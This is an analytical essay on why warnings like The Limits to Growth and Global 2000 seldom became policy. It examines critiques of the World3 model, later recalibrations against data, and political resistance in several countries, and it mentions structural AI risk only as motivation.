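# Why systems-science warnings of civilizational risk rarely became policy, and what follows for research on structural AI risk

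## System-level diagnoses, policy levers and four explanations of what separates them

A system-level diagnosis describes a danger that arises from the interaction of many parts of a society and cannot be traced to one actor's fault. The best-known example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and industry in a finite world. The Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, statesmen and scientists, commissioned it. Later examples include the planetary boundaries framework, which sets cautious limits for variables of the Earth system, and a series of reports on how global risks trigger one another. Many of these works found large audiences, but few directly changed a law or a budget.

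Research on neighbouring problems did become policy. Governments adopted a temperature target, put a money value on a tonne of carbon dioxide, and signed treaties on acid rain and the ozone layer. Nordhaus (1992), an economist and critic of the 1972 book, thought the debate over it found an eager audience because of worry about population and pollution in developing countries and, after 1973, because of rising oil prices and slowing growth in rich ones. He added that "a quieter and more profound scientific revolution" was under way at the same time, with less press attention. People still disagree about why only some of this science became policy. The answer matters to newer fields that also describe dangers without a culprit, such as research on structural AI risk, which is risk from how AI changes incentives, competition and institutions.

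### How a society overshoots a limit

*The Limits to Growth* uses system dynamics, a kind of computer modelling that Jay Forrester created at MIT. The method has few terms, and one hypothetical example illustrates nearly all of them.

In a simple example, a groundwater basin starts full. The water in it is a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time. Rain adds 5 units a year and people pump out 2. These are flows, the rates at which a stock fills and empties. If people pump less than 5 units a year, the surplus spills into a river and the basin stays full, so 5 is the sustainable rate.

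Now suppose pumping grows by 7% a year. Steady percentage growth usually comes from a feedback loop, a chain of causes that leads back to its own beginning. Here, water supports farms, farms earn money, and the money pays for more wells. Modellers call this loop reinforcing, or positive, because it amplifies any change. The basin also has a balancing, or negative, loop. When water runs short, people pump less, and the stock stops falling. But this loop can't act until people learn of the shortage, which takes ten years here because the district needs that long to collect, publish and believe a survey of the water table.

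After *t* years people pump 2 × 1.07^*t* units a year. This reaches the sustainable rate of 5 when 1.07^*t* = 2.5, so *t* = ln 2.5 / ln 1.07, or about 13.5 years. Nothing visible happens then. Ten years later, when people learn of the problem and begin to respond, they are pumping 5 × 1.07^10, or about 9.8 units a year, almost double the sustainable rate. The basin has lost roughly 21 units, more than four years of rain. Cutting back to 5 would only stop the decline. To refill the basin over the following decade, people would have to pump only about 2.9 units a year, less than a third of what they are used to.

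This is overshoot, which *Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004), the thirty-year update of the 1972 book, defines as going beyond a limit by accident. The book treats three causes as jointly necessary and sufficient: growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in the response. Changing the numbers shows what each one does. If the news takes five years to arrive, pumping has reached 7.0 by the time people react. If pumping grows at 3%, it crosses the limit after 31 years and has reached only 6.7 a decade later.

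Doubling the rain delays the crossing of the limit by only about ten years. When the news comes, people are again pumping almost twice the sustainable rate, this time 19.7 units against 10. The world model behind the book has many more loops but behaves in a broadly similar way. Meadows, Randers and Meadows report in *A Synopsis* that when they doubled the world's natural resources in the model, industry grew for another 20 years, but then soaring pollution cut farm yields and population fell anyway.

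The outcome of an overshoot depends on whether the resource recovers. If it does, use can swing around the limit and then settle, which the 2004 update calls damped oscillation. If the overuse does lasting harm, the sustainable rate drops and use has to fall much further, which is called overshoot and collapse. In the basin, for example, the ground might compact as it dries and never again hold as much water.

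The delay deserves the closest look because a warning is meant to shorten it. Some delays are physical. Ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, take years to rise to where they do damage. Others come from what people choose to look at. In an example from *Limits to Growth*, owners of fishing fleets go by their recent catch and have no information about how fast the fish will reproduce. The book also lists a quarrelling bureaucracy and a false theory of how the system responds as sources of delay. A study that forecasts a shortage can inform people early, but it shortens the delay only if they act on it.

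### The four parts of a policy lever

Every number in the example is a total. Pumping has to fall from 9.8 units to 5 or below, but it is spread across well owners who have broken no rules. Someone has to turn the required total into instructions for individual owners.

A policy lever here means a measure with four parts: an addressee who must act, a defined act or quantity, an authority that requires it, and a check with consequences. Suppose the basin has a hundred wells of similar size, and each owner (addressee) may pump at most 0.05 units a year (quantity) under a permit from the water board (authority), which reads the meters and can cancel the permit (check). A tax on pumping has the same four parts, with a price in place of the cap. This is a working definition for comparing cases, and other writers use "lever" more loosely.

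Political science has something similar. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* breaks institutional statements into components to tell rules, norms and shared strategies apart. Watkins (2015), who applied the scheme in a study of a social-ecological system, sets out the test. A rule has five components: who it applies to, a "must", "may" or "must not", an aim, the conditions, and an "or else". A norm lacks the "or else". A strategy also lacks the "must", "may" or "must not", so it only describes what people do. If the water board stops cancelling permits, its cap becomes a norm. If it drops the cap too, only a habit of pumping less in dry years remains, which is a strategy. "The basin is in overshoot" is even further from a rule, because it doesn't mention the well owner.

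Unlike the grammar, the four-part definition treats the authority as a separate component. This difference hardly matters for a water district, but it matters for a planetary danger because there may be no body with the power to require anything of everyone concerned.

A lever can have all four parts and still be a bad one. For example, a hundred permits for 0.1 units each would be enforceable but would drain the basin. The hydrological diagnosis also doesn't settle how to share the 5 units. Equal permits suit the owner of a small farm, while the owner of a large one will argue for shares in proportion to past use.

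### What it means to use research

Whether a warning had "weak uptake" depends on what counts as using it. The standard distinctions go back to Carol Weiss. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) described seven meanings of research use, and later writers mostly work with three.

Instrumental use means that research directly changes a particular decision, as when a water board reads a hydrologist's report and cuts permits. Conceptual use, which Weiss called enlightenment, means that research changes how people see a problem, and so affects decisions later and indirectly. The board's members might start to talk about the basin as something that can run out, and ten years later their successors introduce permits without having read the report. Symbolic use means citing research to support a decision already made, as when a board that always meant to refuse the next town's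 wells cites the report to justify the refusal. Some scholars add a fourth kind. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking*, for example, lists "imposed" use, where an organisation requires its staff to consult research, which is itself a small policy lever aimed at officials.

Each kind of use leaves different evidence. Instrumental use is the strictest standard. *How are mathematical models and results from mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases used*, a study of global health organisations, counts it only where someone can trace a decision to a specific piece of research. Symbolic use is hard to detect because officials may not admit to it or even notice that they are doing it, as *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for assessing research impact, points out. Counting citations in government documents therefore proves little, since a report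 can be cited often without changing anything, or change the terms of a debate without being cited at all.

Instrumental use also seems to be the less common outcome for research in general. Weiss wrote in 1977, in a passage that Conaway quotes, that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Among later surveys, *Looking for interaction* found that conceptual use was more common than other kinds among Dutch local health officials. *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* found that conceptual use was also the main purpose in the agencies it covered, where officials drew on other sorts of information more often for specific actions. This is only a rough baseline, because health officials using epidemiology are very different from governments using a model of the world. Still, it suggests that it is ordinary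 for a study to change no law directly, so the studies that did lead to treaties and prices need explaining at least as much as those that did not.

Conceptual use is slow, which makes it hard to prove. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, the notes of a seminar with Weiss, gives the example of DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Between 60 and 80% of school districts ran it. Randomised evaluations found that the children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Weiss's team interviewed decision-makers in four districts in each of four states and found that many districts had cut back or dropped the programme, some eight years after the first evaluation results. The change can't be credited to the evaluations alone, because Weiss attributed it partly to the fact that teenage drug use was no longer a national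 crisis by then.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the models were too weak to act on. According to Bardi's history of the debate, Nordhaus attacked Forrester's world model in 1973 as measurement without data. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, written for the research institute RAND, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Dennis Meadows oversold their model as a policy tool. If these criticisms are right, officials had good reason not to use it.

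Another explanation is that the warning threatened people powerful enough to keep it from becoming policy. Meadows and colleagues recall that most economists, and many industrialists, politicians and advocates for the Third World, were outraged by the idea of deliberately reducing population growth and consumption. They are describing their own critics, so their account is hardly neutral.

Or perhaps nobody acted because the warnings didn't specify who should. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, summarises the political scientist Deborah Stone's division of causes into accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. A government can regulate or fine a firm that has knowingly caused harm, but it has no such target when the harm comes from interacting feedback loops.

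People who hold the remaining view dispute that the work failed. They think it changes a society's goals, which they regard as a powerful leverage point (a place in a system where a small change can produce a large change in behaviour). They expect particular policies to follow years later under other names, so a search for laws that cite *The Limits to Growth* would miss this influence.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they conflict at several points. The weak-model and threatened-interests explanations rest on much of the same evidence, since a hostile review by an economist can be sound criticism, self-defence or both. Separating them requires a case where governments used a model despite its serious, admitted weaknesses. The social cost of carbon, the present money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, provides a test. Economists calculate it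 with models that join the economy to the climate, and they disagree widely about the result. If officials relied on it anyway, weakness alone cannot explain why the world models' warnings rarely became policy.

Acid rain and ozone are the hard cases for the threatened-interests explanation, because governments wrote binding rules for established industries that stood to lose money. Weiss's early work also gives some reason to doubt the explanation. She asked mental health officials and administrators to rate fifty studies and found, to her surprise, that they rated research that challenged existing policy as more useful. But they meant that it challenged their thinking, not that they would act on it right away, so someone could welcome such research and still fight the regulation that follows from it.

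The explanations conflict most sharply over whether it helps to name who must act. If warnings failed because they didn't say who should act, dividing a limit into shares should bring action. But if powerful interests blocked action, dividing the limit shows the losers what they stand to lose, and they will organise. Weiss noticed that members of Congress listened to lobbyists more readily than to researchers, partly because lobbyists said precisely how a bill should change. That fits both explanations, since lobbyists are specific and also represent interests. The two-degree target is a better test because scientists converted it into a carbon budget, a total of remaining emissions that governments can in principle divide among themselves.

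The goals explanation is the hardest to test, because a defender can always ask for more time or claim credit for a change that had other causes, as the DARE example shows. Testing it requires stating in advance what should change and by when. Reports on interconnected global risks come closest to doing this. They call for governments to prepare for crises that spread from one system to another, and that preparation can be seen in budgets, stockpiles and staff. If none of these has changed after years of widely read reports, it is hard to argue that the goals have changed.

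## The first explanation: the models were too weak to act on

The debate of the 1970s involved two computer models, and critics sometimes attacked one to discredit the other. According to *The Limits to Growth*, Forrester presented a model of the whole world at a two-week conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1970. He published the model, which modellers now call World2, a year later in *World Dynamics*. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* recounts that his former student Dennis Meadows assembled a team to build another version, World3, for the Club of Rome. World3 was the model used in *The Limits to Growth*, which became a bestseller in 1972.

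### How World3 works

World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) counts about 150 variables in the model, which a computer recalculates at each step from their earlier values. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes the two reinforcing loops that produce the growth. A larger population has more births 15 to 30 years later, and more investment builds more industrial capital (factories and machines), which allows more investment.

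In the standard run, which later writers call "business as usual", the modellers left historical trends in place, and resource depletion ended growth. As the best mines and oilfields run out, extracting the same amount of material takes more machinery, which leaves less machinery for making anything else.

A made-up example shows how growth turns into decline as extraction takes more of a society's capital. Suppose a society has 100 units of capital, and each unit not used for extraction makes a third of a unit of goods a year. People reinvest a quarter of the goods, and 5 units of capital wear out annually. If extraction takes 5% of the capital, reinvestment comes to 7.9 units and the capital grows. If extraction takes 40%, reinvestment just replaces what wears out. At 60%, it falls to 3.3 units and the capital shrinks. People could keep the capital steady by reinvesting 5 units, but that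 would leave only 8.3 units of goods for everything else, compared with 23.8 when extraction took 5%.

Purvis's essay *The Limits to Growth*, which shares the book's title, summarises World3's standard run, in which industry declines first, then food and medical supplies, and then population. Nordhaus gives the dates from the 1992 edition, in which food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades, industrial output per person peaks around 2010, and population peaks around 2035.

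The 1972 book had twelve scenarios. Most later work uses the four below, as Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, describes them.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical trends continue | Collapse because resources run out |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the natural resources | Collapse because of pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline as technology becomes more costly, but no collapse |
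| Stabilized world | The same technology, smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off |

The timing of the stabilising policies also matters. When the team postponed them from 1975 to 2000, the simulated world used about as many resources in those 25 years as it used in 125 years when the policies began in 1975.

### Data and birth rates

In "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data" (1973), Nordhaus wrote that none of the 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships in Forrester's model came from data or empirical studies. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, quotes the passage in "Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems" (Resilience, 2018). Interviewed by Oltmans for *On Growth* (1974), Nordhaus compared the modellers to people who announce a cure for cancer because a computer has predicted one, without having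 done any medical research.

Nordhaus told Oltmans that he was talking mainly about World2 because it was the only model generally available. The full technical report on World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, appeared two years after the book. So the most famous criticism of the book was aimed at the earlier model, although the MIT team had invited this by publishing its conclusions before its equations.

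Bardi replies that both teams calibrated their models on historical data but left the data out of their graphs. He also points out that *Models of Doom* (1973), a critical review of World3 by researchers at the University of Sussex, called some of the data insufficient but never claimed there were none. By 1992 Nordhaus had softened the charge, acknowledging "some attempt" to calibrate equations such as the one for population and praising the documentation as unusually careful. He still objected that nobody had estimated the equations statistically, which is a fair complaint about a model meant to guide policy for a century.

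The most specific dispute was about births. Nordhaus objected that Forrester assumed population grows faster as people get richer, while nearly every study had found the opposite. Forrester replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken the model's effect of living standards on births, which holds food, crowding and pollution constant, and compared it with historical data in which all of these changed. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, roughly as they had in reality.

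This reply shows that the model was consistent with the data, but not that it had the right cause for the fall in births. If births rise with living standards when everything else is held constant, the fall in the full run must come from something else, such as crowding or pollution. But if wealth itself leads people to have smaller families, the population of a rich, clean world could level off without a crisis, and World2 would not predict this.

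### Technology and prices

The omission of technical progress did more damage to the models' conclusions. Nordhaus complained to Oltmans that nobody in them ever invents anything, although economists had found that output per unit of input rose by 1.5 to 3% a year for a century. In 1992 he showed how much this matters with a model small enough to solve by hand. Output is

Y = H × L^*a* × R^*b* × T^*c* × K^*d*

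where H is the level of technology, L is labour, R is the resources used each year, T is land and K is capital. The exponents add up to 1. Each is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Land is fixed, capital grows in step with output, population grows at a rate *n*, and resource use shrinks at a rate *m*. Output per person then grows only if technology improves at a rate *h* that satisfies

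*h* > (1 − *a* − *d*)*n* + *bm*

Nordhaus used 0.6 for labour, 0.2 for capital and 0.1 for resources, with population growing at 1% a year and resource use shrinking at 0.5%. The required rate of technical progress is then 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 0.25% a year. The historical rate in rich countries was 1 to 2% a year. With no technical progress, people in this model are about 27% poorer after a century. With progress at 1% a year, they are about two and a half times as rich.

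This also explains why the run with doubled resources didn't impress him. Steady technical progress can offset the decline every year, which a larger stock of resources can't do.

But the formula assumes that capital and labour can replace resources without limit. If every unit of output needs some minimum amount of a resource, the exponent *b* rises towards 1 as the resource becomes scarce, and the other exponents fall towards 0. The required rate is then *n* + *m*, or 1.5% a year, which is six times the earlier figure and in the middle of the historical range. Nordhaus accepted that the argument was "ultimately an empirical matter" and that critics would have overstated their case by calling the pessimistic scenario impossible.

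The Sussex group also thought that Limits underestimated people's ability to invent solutions. The Limits team replied that several of its scenarios did include rapid innovation. Herrington notes that in the 2004 version of the technology scenario, technology improves by 4% a year, and decline still follows because the technology becomes increasingly expensive. Nordhaus's formula assumes that technology improves for free, and much of the disagreement comes from this difference in assumptions about cost.

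Economists also objected that World3 has no prices. Robert Solow, whose 1973 argument Herrington summarises, expected scarcity to make resources more expensive, so people would use less of them or switch to something else. Mercury is an example of such switching. *The Limits to Growth* listed it as dangerously scarce, but manufacturers found better materials for thermometers and batteries, and the world now barely uses it, as Bjorn Lomborg points out in Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits to Constraint*.

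The argument is weaker for pollution. Nordhaus told Oltmans that because clean air and water are public goods, prices can't protect them. Solow expected governments to step in with regulation and taxes, but Herrington cites an estimate that fossil fuels still receive indirect subsidies worth 6.4% of world output. So the economists' case was strong against the standard run, in which resources run out, but much weaker against the scenario with doubled resources, in which pollution causes the collapse.

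Critics also found that small changes to World3's parameters could greatly alter a run. Herrington reports that Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, later repeated these tests and found that the altered runs still ended in overshoot and collapse. But a change to the equations like the one Nordhaus made does remove that pattern.

Some of the policy advice also contained errors. The 1992 edition proposed stabilising industrial output at $350 per person a year, which it equated with European living standards. Nordhaus put actual output per person in rich countries at about $20,170, or 58 times as much. Dennis Meadows told him that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but Nordhaus calculated that it was still too low by a factor of 11. This error alone would have given a finance ministry good reason to disregard the advice.

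### Projection or prediction

The Limits to Growth has always presented its scenarios as projections, not predictions. A projection describes what happens if certain assumptions hold, and a prediction also claims that they will hold. This distinction answers some criticism. For example, Herrington traces the popular claim that the book predicted the exhaustion of resources by 1990 to a 1972 review, and says that the turning points in all the book's graphs come after 2000. The claim about turning points is too generous to the book, since food per person peaks in 1994 in the baseline that Nordhaus read from the 1992 edition.

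Forrester's dates were less accurate. He forecast that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990, but it kept rising. Nordhaus mocked him for the forecast in a 1973 passage that MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020) quotes.

The 1972 book was also bolder than its defenders suggest. It said that without major change "population and industrial growth will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". That is still a prediction, though conditional on nobody acting. The ambiguity about whether such work makes predictions persists. In *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, eoinaldo quotes Johan Rockström, who helped to create the planetary boundaries framework, praising Meadows for always insisting that he made no predictions. Rockström then added that the world still follows "a pathway to disaster".

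Holme (2022), in *50 years of limits to growth*, admires the book but finds this sort of defence disheartening. He calls the book a failure as a book about the future, though an intellectual triumph, and argues that scientists should take its words at face value because the public does. If the model only illustrates how complex systems behave, it is harder to refute, but it also gives officials less to act on, because they need to know what each measure they are considering would probably do.

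### Comparisons with data

Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios, the standard run, the technology scenario and the stabilized world, with what had happened since, first in 2008, using 30 years of data, and again in 2012 and 2014. He found that the standard run fitted best.

Herrington repeated the exercise with the 2004 version of the model and added the scenario with doubled resources. She compared ten variables, including population, food, industrial output, pollution and human welfare, with data that mostly began in 1990 and ended between 2015 and 2020. To count as a match, a scenario had to be within 20% of the latest observed value and within 50% of the latest five-year rate of change. Its normalised root mean square difference, which is the typical error over the whole period as a share of the average observed value, also had to be below 20%.

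Counting ties, the technology scenario was the closest match on seven variables, the doubled-resources scenario on six, the standard run on four and the stabilized world on three. Herrington stresses that these differences are small and could change with another year of data.

The model's most problematic result is for food. In all four scenarios the difference in the rate of change is below −100%, so modelled food per person moved in the opposite direction to the data. In the standard run it fell about 2.4 times as fast as the observed figure rose. Herrington attributes some of the large percentages to small observed changes, but their small size cannot explain the opposite direction.

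Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model itself. They had a program search for values of 35 selected parameters that brought World3 closer to fifty years of data on eight variables. The overall error fell by 18%, from 0.33 to 0.27, and the new run still ended in collapse, caused by resource depletion and starting between 2024 and 2030.

The improvement was uneven. The error for industrial output fell from 0.81 to 0.47, but it rose slightly for food and doubled for human welfare. Some of the new values are also hard to believe. The fitted share of working-age people in the labour force, for example, is 102%. The program had evidently found values that reduced the error, whether or not they were realistic.

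The studies also differ on which scenario the world is following. Herrington found more matches for the doubled-resources scenario than for the standard run, while Nebel and colleagues found the standard run slightly closer, with an error of 0.332 against 0.347. Collapse has a different cause in each scenario, so a government worried about the standard run would conserve minerals and fuels, while one worried about the doubled-resources scenario would cut pollution first.

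People have begun to check the new forecast. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a blog article whose author ran the recalibrated program, reports that an expected economic slump did not occur and concludes that the model can give only rough guidelines. This is informal evidence, and the period that Nebel and colleagues identified isn't over.

### Why an early fit cannot confirm a later collapse

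The groundwater basin from the earlier example shows the problem with most of these comparisons. By the time people learned of the shortage, the basin had lost about 21 units of water. If it started with 21 units, it is now empty, but if it started with 1,000, it is nearly full. The pumping record up to that point is the same in both cases, so a model of either basin would fit it perfectly. The fit confirms that pumping grew by 7% a year, but not how much water remains.

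Probability theory gives the same answer. Evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If someone puts the odds of a collapse at one to four, data that are equally likely whether or not a collapse is coming leave those odds unchanged. The odds would rise to three to four only if the data were three times as likely when a collapse is coming as when it isn't.

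World3's scenarios are hard to tell apart for much of the period that researchers have tested. Herrington notes that they separate clearly only after 2020. In the comparison by Nebel and colleagues, the error for population is about 2% both in the standard run and with doubled resources. Herrington's data on remaining resources can't distinguish these two scenarios, because she measures resources as a share of the original stock, and on that scale their curves are identical. Both studies compare World3's scenarios only with one another, and not with an ordinary model of economic growth, which might have fitted just as well.

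Data from the 2020s are a better test, but the pandemic complicates them. Nebel and colleagues point to a fall in human welfare from 2019 and a rise in the death rate in 2020, but acknowledge that World3 can't reproduce short-term events such as Covid-19. A correctly timed peak also wouldn't confirm what World3 projects after it. Nebel and colleagues consider their calibration valid only while the curves are rising, because people would probably reorganise the economy during a collapse, whereas World3 keeps the relationships between its variables fixed.

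### What would support this explanation

Officials in the 1970s could find respectable reasons not to rely on World3, but those reasons may not explain what they did. The view that the models were too weak to act on would gain support if, among models of the same problem, those with better data and forecasting records had more influence on decisions.

If officials relied heavily on a disputed model, that would count against this explanation, and the social cost of carbon is the test case. Nordhaus criticized Forrester's work for lacking sound data, and MacroBusiness makes the same criticism of Nordhaus's later models of the economics of climate change.

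Such a test has to allow for the kind of result a model produces. World3 treats the world as a single unit, so its results aren't specific to any one government. By contrast, Nordhaus's 1992 article contains a two-line pollution model. It assumes that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would be catastrophic, that two-thirds of emissions stay in the air at first, and that the gas remains there for about 120 years. Under these assumptions, the highest sustainable rate of emissions is about 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, compared with an actual rate of 6 billion at the time.

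Nordhaus warned that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic, so the small model was no better supported than World3. But it produced a limit in tonnes, which governments could at least try to divide among themselves. If officials prefer models like this one, it may be because they can divide up the result, rather than because the models are more accurate.

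## The second explanation: the warning threatened powerful interests

Dennis Meadows and Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, think that decision-makers understood the warning and refused to act on it. In a 2012 speech, Meadows described defenders of growth who invent a new rationale each time the facts disprove the last. Randers quoted Jeffrey Immelt, the head of General Electric, who had said in 2010, "We know the solution. But we don't like it." *The Influence of Limits to Growth and Global 2000 on U.S. Environmental Governance* (Lerner, Fujikura and colleagues, 2016) cites both remarks.

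Sympathizers don't all agree. An essay on the website Resilience, published a year before the book's fiftieth anniversary, blames people's capacity to ignore bad news by telling "noble lies", above all to themselves. The Club of Rome's *The age of stubborn hope* (2026), a history on the organisation's own website, credits the book with pushing governments to confront resource scarcity and environmental damage.

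The claim of refusal is easier to test if refusal means that officials received the warning, understood it and rejected it because of what they or their supporters stood to lose. This definition excludes people who deceived themselves and people who never heard of the book. Meadows himself wasn't consistent about this. In the same speech he described a failure to understand, saying that people don't recognise the limits to growth as a cause of today's problems and probably never will.

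### A warning from inside industry

The people who commissioned the study had a large stake in economic growth. Aurelio Peccei, who founded the Club of Rome with Alexander King, was a manager at Fiat. King directed scientific affairs at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies.

Historians disagree about which of these connections mattered more. Matthias Schmelzer has argued that the Club grew mainly out of the OECD's staff and studies. *The limits to growth and development* (Melsted, Mody and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to Peccei's business career in Latin America. He had helped set up ADELA, an investment company for the region that began with 124 corporate shareholders. King contacted him after reading his speech at ADELA's opening in 1965. In it, Peccei spoke about nuclear war, automation and the gap between rich and poor countries, and hardly mentioned overpopulation,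 scarcity or pollution.

On either account, the warning came from inside the establishment it was supposed to threaten, which shows that industrialists did not all see their interests the same way. This doesn't refute the interests explanation, because the findings startled many of the Club's own members.

### Britain, West Germany and Italy

In Britain, the warning reached the top of government before *The Limits to Growth* was published. *Towards The Limits to Growth?* (Seefried 2011) quotes a July 1971 letter from Alan Cottrell, chief scientific adviser to Edward Heath's government. Cottrell called Forrester's approach the most important development of its kind since Keynes's *General Theory*, the basis of postwar economic policy.

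According to Turnbull's *Simulating the global environment* (2018), in a passage reproduced on the website All Our Yesterdays, Heath then allowed a study of whether Britain could build its own world model. In September, Cottrell told a meeting of civil servants that it would take £50,000 and four staff. One objected that the Treasury already had a more sophisticated model for its forecasts, but the group liked the general idea and proposed further work.

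A lack of money was hardly the obstacle. The response to the 1967 wreck of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* had cost £250,000 a week, according to Turchetti's *The UK government's environmentalism*.

The government then set up a Committee on World Future Trends, with members from several ministries. Seefried reports that the committee identified two future problems: population growth in developing countries and Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials. Criticism of economic growth played no part in its work. So officials had studied the warning and kept the parts that suited a trading nation.

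Another British case offers better evidence for the interests explanation. Turchetti studied how British officials dealt with the environmental programme that Richard Nixon promoted within NATO. The officials could see which industries might lose, and they tended to protect them by ranking environmental threats below business and industrial priorities, especially when large projects such as oil tankers and the supersonic airliner Concorde were at stake.

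West German politicians were more receptive to the criticism of growth. Chancellor Willy Brandt thought zero growth would be an insult to people in poverty, but he accepted that growth measured only in quantity did damage. His Social Democrats put "quality of life" in the title of their 1972 election manifesto. That same year, Richard von Weizsäcker told the rival Christian Democrats that growth was "not an absolute value, but a dependent variable". Both parties came to speak of "qualitative growth", which was supposed to respect nature and social needs.

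Seefried notes that this formula allowed the Christian Democrats to absorb the criticism without giving up their economic model. Neither party adopted the book's call for a deliberate end to the growth of population and capital. Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democrat who wanted to go further, left the party and helped found the Greens.

When recession came in 1974–75, zero growth seemed likely to cause unemployment, and some people began to think environmental policy was slowing the economy. In Britain, too, the Labour Party and the unions cared more about jobs and industrial disputes. The warning therefore also threatened the interests of ordinary workers, who had good reason to worry about a plan to stop growth.

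The clearest business opposition was in Italy. Piccioni, a historian at the University of Calabria, counted at least fifteen articles that discussed or mentioned the book between April and August 1972 in *Sole 24 Ore*, the newspaper of the employers' federation Confindustria. All but one short letter rejected the book. He thinks Confindustria quickly understood what the book's political success would mean for companies. But *Corriere della Sera*, a leading national newspaper owned by a wealthy Milanese family, supported the Club of Rome.

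Other Italian institutions lost interest for different reasons. A Senate committee studied early results of the MIT work in the spring of 1971, but its activity soon tapered off. The Catholic Church had begun to speak about the environment in 1970, then grew cautious because the book's call for slower population growth raised the issue of birth control. The Italian society of economists devoted its annual meeting to ecology in late 1973, but only ten of the twenty-two speakers mentioned the book and about two discussed it in detail. Piccioni describes the economists as disoriented. They knew little about the subject, which explains their silence more simply than a threatened interest does.

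### The objection from poorer countries

Some of the strongest opposition came from people with little power. In mid-1971, Dennis Meadows presented World3 to about twenty Latin American scientists in Rio de Janeiro. They objected that two-thirds of humanity already lived with crises like those he projected for the future, and that a policy of global equilibrium would preserve existing inequalities. If world output stays constant, a poor country can grow only if another country shrinks. World3, which had no separate countries, couldn't represent this conflict.

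The Club's leaders accepted the point. Carroll Wilson, a member who taught at MIT, wrote to Peccei in February 1972 that perceptive people in poorer countries could "see through the arithmetic" and knew what it meant for their hopes of Western living standards. In a commentary added to the book, the Club gave rich countries the main responsibility, but the model stayed the same. Léopold Senghor, the president of Senegal, later told an interviewer that Western man "stuffs himself with fat and sugar" and that Senegal had not yet reached that stage.

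After the Rio meeting, nineteen researchers, mostly from Argentina, Brazil and Chile, set out to build an alternative at the Fundación Bariloche, an Argentine research institute. The Club of Rome paid for a feasibility study, and a Canadian development agency became the main funder.

Melsted and colleagues describe how the Bariloche model reversed World3's procedure. The researchers first described a society they wanted, in which production would serve basic needs for food, housing, health and education. They then used a computer to test whether each of four regions (the rich countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia) could reach it. In the model, if the policies began in 1980, Latin America would meet everyone's basic needs by the early 1990s and Africa by 2010. Asia failed because of population growth and the rising cost of food, but succeeded by 2020 when the researchers allowed it to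 import food.

These results depend on the generous assumption that a society without wasteful consumption would be compatible with its environment. The team also rejected fixed limits on resources. The model therefore couldn't show whether pollution would stop the growth the team recommended. It showed that the goal was feasible if physical limits weren't the main constraint, but the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

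The report appeared in 1976, the year of a military coup in Argentina. The institute had relied mainly on government money, and under the junta its staff fell from 220 to 15. Many of the modellers spent years in exile. Even so, the International Labour Organization, UNESCO and other UN bodies took up the institute's central idea of basic needs.

### *Global 2000* and the Reagan administration

American officials at first had little to say about *The Limits to Growth*. Gerald Barney, who later led the government's own study, recalled them explaining that they had no global study and no model for making one. In May 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered a study of population, resources and the environment up to 2000. The State Department and the Council on Environmental Quality, which advised the White House, ran it with help from other federal agencies, thirteen in all. The staff took the agencies'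 existing models of separate sectors, made their assumptions consistent and added feedback between them.

*The Global 2000 Report to the President* projected a more crowded, more polluted and ecologically less stable world if trends continued. The report took six months to write and two years to review. Barney attributed the long review partly to the unreliable models but mostly to hostile reviewers who wanted to alter the findings. The White House's public relations staff also worried that more bad news would hurt Carter's re-election campaign. Under this pressure the team wrote fourteen drafts of the summary, which added nine months. So some of the resistance came from the president's own side, which wanted to protect his re-election.

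The report came out on 24 July 1980, about six months before Carter left office. Without the last nine months of delay, he would have had about fifteen months to act on it. That might have been long enough to start a programme, but Ronald Reagan could still have ended it.

Reagan said during the campaign that he doubted anyone could predict the long term, because nobody can foresee new technology. In 1984 his administration told a UN population conference that it had disagreed with the report's "call for governmental supervision and control". The administration gave priority to technological progress and economic expansion.

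Here officials had clearly received the warning, and they rejected it in public. But their stated reasons don't show that they were protecting an industry. Reagan's doubt about forecasts fits the first explanation, that the models were too weak to act on. His administration's objection to government control could reflect business interests, sincere conviction or both. Lerner and colleagues report a suspicion that companies amplified sceptics, much as Exxon funded denial of climate change, but they name no company that did this to *Global 2000*.

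Obstacles within Congress would have slowed action even without organised opposition. Several committees shared authority over the environment, so a measure that cut across their subjects might need the support of four or five, each of which could demand compromises. Members also faced elections long before the benefits of a costly reform would appear.

### What the American interviews can show

Lerner and colleagues relied mainly on interviews because few official documents cite either report. Between December 2015 and February 2016, they spoke to eight people for 30 to 90 minutes each. Four others, three of them former government officials, didn't agree to take part. The researchers also reviewed memoirs, speeches, congressional records and presidential archives.

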